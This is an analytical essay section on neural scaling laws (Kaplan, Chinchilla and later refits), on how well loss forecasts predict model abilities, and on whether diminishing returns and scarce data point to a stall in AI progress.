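The first two premises of the argument against a winter concern only the loss: developers can measure how it falls, and the curve they measure continues past existing models. The evidence for the first is strong. The second has passed some hard tests, but more than one curve usually fits a set of small training runs, and these curves can give very different losses at the scale of the next big model.

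### Three power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found a separate power law for each thing a developer can increase:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

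Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the training compute. $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ are fitted constants that depend on how text is split into tokens. Each law applies when nothing else limits the model's performance, so the law for $N$ assumes plenty of data.

The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly. Ten times the parameters cut it by 16 per cent, ten times the data by 20 per cent, and ten times the compute by 11 per cent. The reduction from compute is the smallest because a developer has to divide the extra compute between a larger model and more data.

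The compute law held over a hundred-millionfold range, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the top of that range. For a fixed number of parameters, making the network much deeper and narrower, or shallower and wider, changed the loss by only a few per cent. A developer can therefore forecast loss from totals such as parameter count and compute, without modelling every design choice.

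Like the formula Branwen used, these equations leave out the floor, the error that no training can remove. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends would have to level off, but their measurements did not show where.

### The Chinchilla equation

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted one equation to the results. The equation added a floor to the predicted loss, a minimum that remains however large the model and its dataset become. It is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they then built to test their conclusions.

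$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. They estimated it at 1.69.
- $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, with $A = 406.4$ and $\alpha = 0.34$.
- $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A developer with ten times as much compute who increases both equally would multiply each by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

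| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| **Predicted loss** | **1.94** | **1.86** |

The total loss falls by less than 4 per cent, but the part above the floor falls by 29 per cent, from 0.247 to 0.175.

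The equation also gives a law for compute alone. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, derives it by choosing the best $N$ and $D$ for each budget and substituting them back:

$$L(C)\approx E+K\,C^{-\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $K$ is another constant. With the constants above, $\kappa$ is about 0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of whatever loss is still above the floor.

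### Forecasting a large run

To predict a large model's loss by extending a curve from smaller runs, a laboratory must first choose a network design, a mix of training text, and rules for adjusting the training settings as models grow. It uses these for every run, then compares the large model's final loss with the forecast.

The best-known example is GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the big run began, without looking at any of that run's results. The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training data. The forecast matched the final loss "with high accuracy", but the report gives no figure for the error. OpenAI also published the forecast only after it had succeeded, and a company whose forecast failed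 might well have kept quiet. (OpenAI and Anthropic published further loss curves in late 2026.)

Marin, an open research project, avoided this problem by registering its forecast in advance. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of models trained with the same recipe. The largest has 25 billion parameters and used $10^{23}$ operations. The team predicted its final loss to within 0.2 per cent from runs with about a 300th of that compute. This is the cleanest test of premise 2 so far, although the model is small by commercial standards, with about a sixth of Chinchilla's compute.

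Extrapolation has also worked outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports forecasts for five models trained on particle-physics data with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. It reports an average error of 0.26 per cent and a maximum of 0.66 per cent.

Percentages like these can make a forecast look more accurate than it is, because most of the loss is a floor that scaling can't remove. It is fairer to compare the error with the improvement from scaling. In the Chinchilla example, ten times the compute lowers the total loss by 3.7 per cent. An error of 0.2 per cent is about a twentieth of that gain, which is very good, but an error of 4 per cent would be larger than the gain itself.

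### Why good curves gave bad advice

Kaplan and colleagues also used their laws to recommend how to use more compute. For a tenfold increase, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. The largest models of the next two years fitted this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

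Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier mistake partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly training shrinks its adjustments to the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for all their models. A model does best when the schedule ends as its training data runs out, so measuring loss partway through a long schedule made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. This bias made data look more valuable, most of all at small budgets, so the need for data seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it really does. Many of the models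 also had under 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in the supposedly straight line, so extrapolating from very small models gives a different best size than extrapolating from larger ones.

The law for the loss held despite this mistake because the loss is not very sensitive to the recipe. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss barely changes across model sizes near the ideal one. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs only 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. Runs with models near the ideal size therefore trace the overall fall in loss quite well, even if they are a poor guide to the ideal size itself. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for fitting scaling laws, similarly found that an equation can match the measured losses without recovering the constants that generated them.

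A small difference in loss can be worth a lot of money. Putting Gopher's size and data into the Chinchilla equation gives a loss of 1.99, only 3 per cent above Chinchilla's 1.94. But the equation also gives 1.99 for a model with 35 billion parameters and 700 billion tokens, which would need a quarter of Chinchilla's compute. Investors who paid for the large models of 2021 got roughly the loss the curve predicted, but they could have got it for much less money.

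This kind of mistake does not threaten a stall, since correcting it made models better than the old curve predicted, but it does weaken the claim that investors know what a given sum will buy. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found another source of error in a popular method that fits a parabola to each valley and takes the lowest point as the best model size. Real valleys are usually lopsided, so the method can miss the best size even on noise-free data. When they applied it to published runs for Meta's Llama 3, it recommended about 60 per cent too many tokens for the largest model. They estimated that this would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute, or $1.4 million. The waste is small relative to the error because the valley is so flat.

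### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla paper gave sound advice, but its equation was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tested the equation in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The published equation fitted these points badly.

One cause was rounding. The paper's source files gave $\beta$ as 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original authors confirmed. Stopping early also explained the implausibly narrow error ranges. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that ranges this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, when the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

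Their own fit has a loss floor of 1.82, with $A = 482$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085$ and $\beta = 0.366$. This fit changes the worked example as follows.

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the compute | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Chinchilla's loss above the floor | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Fall in that part from ten times the compute | 29% | 34% |

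The total losses predicted by the two versions differ by no more than about 3 per cent. The versions differ much more on how much improvement was left after Chinchilla, which is more relevant to whether progress will stall. The refitted constants give about a third less remaining improvement.

Refitting the constants did not change the practical advice. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways, only one of which used this equation. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the other two methods gave about 20, which is also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The refitted constants also give about 20.

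### How far the curve can be extended

Even a correctly fitted equation may be one of many that match the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla equation by the usual method to each of four published series of training runs, including those for Llama 3 and Delphi. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended all the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146.

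Part of this spread arose because the usual fitting method had not always found the best constants. But on an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible fit but disagreed by a factor of 75. In the Chinchilla equation, 14 times more compute lowers the total loss by only about 4 per cent, so forecasts that look close on a graph of loss can imply very different computing costs.

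This seems to conflict with Delphi, whose forecast succeeded at about the same distance, probably because Marin chose its method well. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of predicting the losses of seven large Delphi runs from 81 smaller ones. Marin's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average, and an ordinary Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149. The Chinchilla error is about twice the gain from ten times more compute in the worked example, though the comparison is rough because the two used different test text. The losses were regular enough to predict, but fitting the standard equation to the small runs alone would have given a badly wrong forecast.

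The best method in *Meta Models* learned corrections to the Chinchilla fit from the details of each run. Its average error was 0.009, but the error rose from 0.005 at $10^{21}$ operations to 0.032 at $10^{23}$. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a small error in the exponent changes the slope of the fitted line, so the gap between forecast and result widens with every tenfold increase in compute. Uncertainty about the loss floor adds to the error.

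A different equation can improve predictions, but how much depends on which runs are used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an equation that combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla equations. When fitted to a restricted selection of runs from one large dataset, its error on the runs farthest from that selection was about a sixth of the Chinchilla equation's. It was barely better when fitted to the full set of runs.

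The direction of an error matters as well as its size. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports on models trained on text of mixed quality, some of it repeated. An ordinary scaling law fitted to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters predicted that larger models would reach lower losses than they did. Anyone who paid for a larger model based on that prediction would have been disappointed, whereas Kaplan's recipe had left room for better results than expected.

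### Theories of the power law

A theory of why losses follow power laws might settle which curve to trust. Kaplan and colleagues said in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and that this made it hard to tell when to rely on them. There are several explanations of why the power laws hold.

One explanation of scaling laws treats training as approximation. If the meaning of a passage depends on $d$ independent features, and a model covers the space of possible passages with a grid of patches, then halving the distance between patches takes $2^d$ times as many patches. Error therefore falls as a power of the model's size, with an exponent that shrinks as $d$ grows. Kaplan and colleagues mention a rough version of this idea, in which the exponent is the inverse of the number of relevant features.

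Another theory, by Eric Michaud and colleagues, assumes that predicting text takes many separate skills, that some are needed far more often than others, and that models learn the most common ones first. If the skill at rank $k$ is needed with a frequency proportional to $1/k^{1+a}$, then the skills still missing after the first $n$ have a combined frequency proportional to $1/n^{a}$, which is a power law. The loss curve would bend if rare skills followed a different pattern from common ones, and small models could not reveal this because they never learn the rare skills.

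Hoffmann and colleagues used statistical reasoning to choose the form of their equation. Its three terms represent the loss due to the unpredictability of text, the limits of the network, and the limits of its training. For simple cases, theory suggested exponents of about one half, but the measured values were 0.34 and 0.28, so the exponents had to be taken from measurements.

More recently, Lu has tried to explain why the same law holds despite changes in chips and software. He interprets the $C$ in the equation as the amount of abstract mathematical work, and says better engineering reduces the resources needed for that work without changing what it achieves. This interpretation assumes that the law itself holds.

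These theories allow for a floor below which loss cannot fall, but none of them predicts its value. Researchers have to estimate it from the data, and the estimates vary widely. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two equations to the same 117 training runs on computer code. The first implied a floor of about 0.22, with an average error of 1.03 per cent. The second fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82 per cent, but implied a floor of zero. That is hard to believe, since a model would have to predict every arbitrary name that a programmer might choose.

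Kaplan and colleagues estimated an end point from a conflict between two of their laws. Their recipe increased training data so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible under the law for data. The two predictions met at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than three times what GPT-3 used, and a loss of about 1.7. They conjectured that a model at this point would have learned everything that can be reliably learned from text, though they thought the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way.

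Kaplan's laws for compute and data collide largely because the recipe increases data slowly as compute grows. If data instead grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, Kaplan's data law gives a loss proportional to $C^{-0.048}$. This is almost the same as the $C^{-0.050}$ of the compute law, so the lines hardly converge. Meta later trained the largest Llama 3 model with about 440,000 petaflop/s-days, 44 times the compute at which the laws were estimated to collide.

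### Extrapolating without a theory

Without a theory, the case for extending a curve is that similar curves have held under similar conditions when extended about as far. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends checking a curve by leaving out the largest of the small runs, predicting them from the rest, and repeating runs with different random starting values. If the prediction errors grow steadily in one direction, the curve's slope or floor is probably changing. The paper also notes that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve itself, which makes the past record weaker evidence.

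Such checks can detect a bend only if it begins within the range of the small runs. For instance, a laboratory that is about to run out of good text would see nothing unusual in its small runs, because these use only a fraction of the supply. Premise 2, that a coming stall would show early in cheap experiments, is therefore too strong. A gradual approach to the floor would show early, provided the estimate of the floor is good, but some other causes of a stall would not.

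The warning may also come later than the large multiples suggest. OpenAI used small runs to predict the loss of a model that was already in training, so it was forecasting months ahead at most. To forecast years ahead, a developer has to extend the curve past the largest model anyone has trained. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Bengio and colleagues reported, a 300-fold extrapolation would cover about three and a half years. Developers would almost certainly change their data and methods in that time and would have to measure the curve again after each major change.

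## Does a predictable loss give predictable abilities?

The third premise of the argument against a winter is that a lower loss makes models better at tasks people care about. This is broadly true when developers train their models the same way and average the scores over many tasks. It is much less reliable for any single task, and it can fail completely when developers change the training after pretraining.

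### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made an early challenge to the idea that a predictable loss gives predictable abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Models from Google's LaMDA series improved only at 68 billion parameters, with about five times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, so the threshold for one series was a poor predictor of the threshold for the other.

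Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, and GPT-3's developers suspected the network's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, later beat chance without the design changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested. An investor who saw the flat scores in 2020 could reasonably have concluded that more compute would not help.

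Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks and found that it fell as model size increased, even among small models whose scores were near chance. These models were improving, but their losses didn't indicate the size at which the scores would start to rise.

### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a task has $n$ steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, its chance of getting the whole task right is $p^n$. The table applies this to a ten-step task, with invented probabilities for five models of increasing size.

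| Model | Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

Each model is 10 percentage points more accurate on each step than the one before. If the test gave partial credit, the scores would rise in a straight line. With all-or-nothing scoring, the first three models look almost useless and the last two seem to gain the ability suddenly. On a test with 100 such tasks, models A and B would each probably score zero.

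Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also reviewed claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent of these claims relied on two scores, both of which mark an answer either right or wrong.

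This partly rescues premise 3, because a developer who measures single steps can see an improvement coming. But a small error in the forecast for single steps becomes a larger error in the forecast for the whole task. If a developer expects model E to get 93 per cent of steps right instead of 90, the forecast for the whole task is 48 per cent instead of 35. The whole task matters because customers usually pay for finished work, and a computer program with nine correct steps out of ten may not run at all.

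The explanation doesn't cover every case. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where there is no chain of steps for errors to build up in. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) objected in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that gradual scores can also mislead. One example is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On four-option questions with evenly spread right answers, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25 per cent gets 0.75. The second score is twice as good, but neither model has learned anything about the questions.

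Du and colleagues found that some abilities still improve suddenly even when measured with gradual scores, and concluded that an ability appears once the loss falls below a threshold. If they are right, loss is a better guide to ability than model size is. But a developer whose models have not yet reached the threshold still has no trend in that ability to extrapolate.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

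In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how closely the result tracked compute at each step of the calculation from the model's probabilities to its final score. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. That fell to 40 per cent when they calculated the right answer's share of the probability given to all the options. Converting the shares into right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlation further.

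The link between loss and test score weakens because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 4 per cent and the most likely wrong answer 3 per cent, while a larger model gives them 10 and 12 per cent. The larger model has more than doubled the probability of the right answer, yet it gets the question wrong. A developer could use the falling loss to predict the rise from 4 to 10 per cent, but would need a separate forecast for the wrong answer.

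### How many tasks follow the loss

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used published results from a study by Samir Gadre and colleagues to check whether scores on 46 tasks improved along a simple curve as the loss fell. Scores on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, did so. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, fell as models grew, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to forecast.

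Some results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset reached good scores sooner than models trained on C4 when the loss was measured on web text. When it was measured on computer code, the order was reversed. Small differences in the test can matter too. On a test of common sense, Gadre's team found that scores rose and fell, while another team found a clean trend. Gadre's team had offered models fewer answer choices, among other differences in method.

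The 39 per cent figure comes from one team's models and gives every task equal weight, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better measurement may make more tasks predictable. Gadre's team had found clearer trends by averaging over dozens of tasks. This average may be good enough for a company that sells a general assistant, but a company that sells a tool for one kind of work needs a forecast for that work.

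Earlier research found that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if their size and design differ, provided their pretraining data is the same. This strongly supports a link between loss and ability. But a later paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the abilities can still be hard to predict. To use the link for a forecast, a developer needs an existing model with the loss in question, and nobody has one when planning a record-breaking training run.

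### Better forecasts of test scores

Newer methods have reduced the errors considerably. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and related accuracy directly to compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $Q$ is the share of questions the model gets right, $C$ is the training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, $Q$ is first adjusted for guessing. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. A model that starts at 6 per cent then climbs to 25, 50, 71 and 84 per cent with successive tenfold increases. The share of correct answers therefore rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, while the underlying law stays the same.

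The Apple team fitted this law to twelve tests and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points. The predictions were accurate but fairly short-range, and the fit excluded models that scored within 5 points of chance. The method is therefore least helpful for abilities that have not yet started to appear.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to make predictions from models that score near zero. They helped the models by either showing them part of a worked solution or letting a stronger model influence the words they produced. They then fitted one curve to the effects of model size and amount of help, and used it to predict scores without help.

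One test of the method used Marin's Delphi models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model solved 25.9 per cent of them. Using only models with up to a thousandth of its compute, the method predicted this score to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, about half the actual score. Across several model families and harder tests, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

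These forecasts were for models that already existed. The method also generally needs worked solutions, which nobody has for unsolved problems in mathematics, so it could not have forecast when a model would solve one.

### Equal loss, different ability

Most of this research compares models trained in the same way, but companies keep changing their training. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence of how much these changes matter in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026). He compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

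| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so the losses can only be compared within one company. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly equal losses, but o3 scored 22 points higher. This is a large gap, since 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on the similar scale in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, which happens after developers measure the pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less.

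Premise 3 is probably true in a narrower form: a lower loss brings more ability if the later training stays the same. OpenAI gave o1 and o3 extensive reasoning training, but not GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the model with the lower loss had the higher score. This is only one pair, but Kaplan also considers loss an excellent research tool, and writes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

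Predictable loss is a poor basis for premise 4, that investors can work out what the next model will be worth. An investor who had only the loss curve would have expected o3 to be about as capable as GPT-4o, when it was more capable, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence of a stall. The same investor would have overestimated GPT-4.5. Its loss was as good as the scaling laws predicted, but models with higher losses outscored it, so a falling loss doesn't guarantee a competitive product.

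Epoch AI warns that the tests behind the index's recent gains are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 may be much smaller on tasks such as editing a novel.

Pachocki had published OpenAI's losses twelve days earlier, and he emphasized pretraining. He called progress in building better compressors "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI". According to his figures, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.70 to 0.68.

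Both views can be partly right, because Pachocki describes several years of progress, while most of Kaplan's examples are models released within months of each other. But OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning throughout Pachocki's period, so his figures can't separate the two causes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress then came almost entirely from later training.

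Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, who replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Yudkowsky's point goes slightly too far if taken literally. Krajewski and colleagues report that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average result on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with a thousandth of the compute. However, that was one test, and OpenAI noted that some individual problems did not follow the trend. Yudkowsky's point is much stronger for abilities such as research mathematics. Branwen admitted in 2020 that he did not know what a far lower loss would bring, and Pachocki linked the mathematical results to a loss of 0.76 only after they had happened. Pachocki did state his expectation for a loss of 0.70 to 0.68 in advance, but he named no particular ability, so almost any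 impressive result would seem to confirm it.

### Trends over time

Someone who gives up on the loss could track ability directly and extend the trend. One way is to use a capability index. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built theirs by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability $c$ and the benchmark's difficulty $d$:

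$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(c-d)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent on it, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Fitting all the values together puts old and new models on one scale, even if they were never given the same test. The other common measure is METR's time horizon, developed by an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

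Both measures have risen fairly steadily for years at a time, but the pace has changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent from October 2024. When Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, the best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. Several other curves fitted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

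*nostalgebraist's Shortform* adds that only OpenAI's models showed this speed-up at first, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. A steady industry trend can therefore hide sharp changes at the companies people invest in.

A bigger weakness is that a trend over time continues only if the efforts behind it keep growing. Models improve because companies buy more compute and researchers find better methods. Suppose an index rises 10 points a year while training compute grows fivefold and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, so the index rises about 8.5 points for every tenfold increase. If companies stop increasing their compute and methods keep improving at the same pace, the index will rise by only about 4 points a year, a slowdown that nobody could have predicted from a graph of scores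 against dates.

The trend is therefore a circular argument for continued funding, because it depends on the growth in spending that it is meant to justify. A scaling law avoids this problem because it relates the result to compute, however much a company buys. A company can also test a scaling law this month by training a few small models, but it would have to wait to test a trend over time.

Forecasters have a practical reason to use dates anyway. As *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) explains, a law based on compute misses better methods in newer model families, so it would predict scores that are too low. But forecasters can't tell from dates when a new method will arrive. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests predictions of models' abilities one semester ahead, and one approach underestimated how good the reasoning models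 of early 2025 would be at mathematics. Even the loss, which is fairly predictable from compute, has not followed one trend over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Measuring models' abilities is also becoming harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the skills used in AI research. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores level off even if the models keep improving, and an investor could mistake the plateau for a stall in progress.

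## Do diminishing returns and scarce data lead to a stall?

Scaling laws have always predicted diminishing returns, and the measured exponents are so small that returns diminish quickly. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.05. Halving the loss would therefore take $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asks why such a curve impressed anyone. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord writes that in any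 other part of life, we would hope to notice an improvement after putting in 70 times the resources.

Ord's answer is that developers had a lot of room to spend more. Training runs were still so cheap that a large company could afford to make them thousands of times bigger, and the possible reward was software that could replace more than half of human labour. He calls the result "poor but predictable scaling". Developers have less room now, since at the $500 million that Bengio and colleagues gave for the largest runs, another 70-fold step would cost $35 billion unless compute became cheaper.

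Halving the total loss is a harsh test, though, because training cannot remove most of it. With the published Chinchilla constants, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94. Halving only the removable part would take about 90 times more compute, or about 50 times with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. That is still expensive, but it is close to the increase in compute from one GPT generation to the next.

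### When diminishing returns are a warning

In November 2024, two months before Ord's essay, the economist Scott Sumner suggested in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* that language models faced severe diminishing returns to data. He compared them to someone who has absorbed 10 good economics books and then reads 100 more without even doubling what they know. Branwen agreed in the comments, but replied that returns in AI had always diminished, and that people in the field already knew this in detail because they used the power laws to design their models.

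For Branwen, the real warning is a result worse than the known power laws predict. He repeats this definition in a very short post, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*. The press was then reporting that new models had disappointed several AI companies, and Branwen listed things that might have happened:

- The training run broke down.
- The model trained normally but predicted text worse than the curve said it would.
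- The company used perhaps 10 times GPT-4's compute instead of 100 times, so a subtle gain was all anyone should have expected.
- The model predicted text as well as expected, but its benchmark scores did not rise.
- The benchmark scores rose, but users found the model no more useful.

A model would be evidence that the scaling law had bent only if it predicted text worse than the curve implies for its compute. A small gain from a small increase in compute would confirm the law. If the model predicted text well but was no better at tasks, premise 3, which links loss to ability, would have failed. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the model's loss and compute, which companies were keeping secret. So even if the curves give good warning of a stall, only people inside the company may see it.

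### A wall on one benchmark

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) plots the scores of well-known models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against their training compute. Shukla anchored an S-shaped curve to two of the models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The curve levels off near 95 per cent. Along it, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at $10^{25}$ operations, 3 points at $10^{26}$ and less than 1 point beyond $10^{27}$. Shukla concludes that investors should look for useful applications instead of bigger models.

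Almost all of this flattening comes from the way the test is scored. Nobody can score more than 100 per cent, so the gains have to shrink near the top even if the models improve as fast as ever. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute quadruples the number of right answers a model gives for each wrong one:

| Compute | Right answers per wrong answer | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
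| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | |
| 10 | 4 | 80.0% | 30.0 |
| 100 | 16 | 94.1% | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 98.5% | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 256 | 99.6% | 1.1 |

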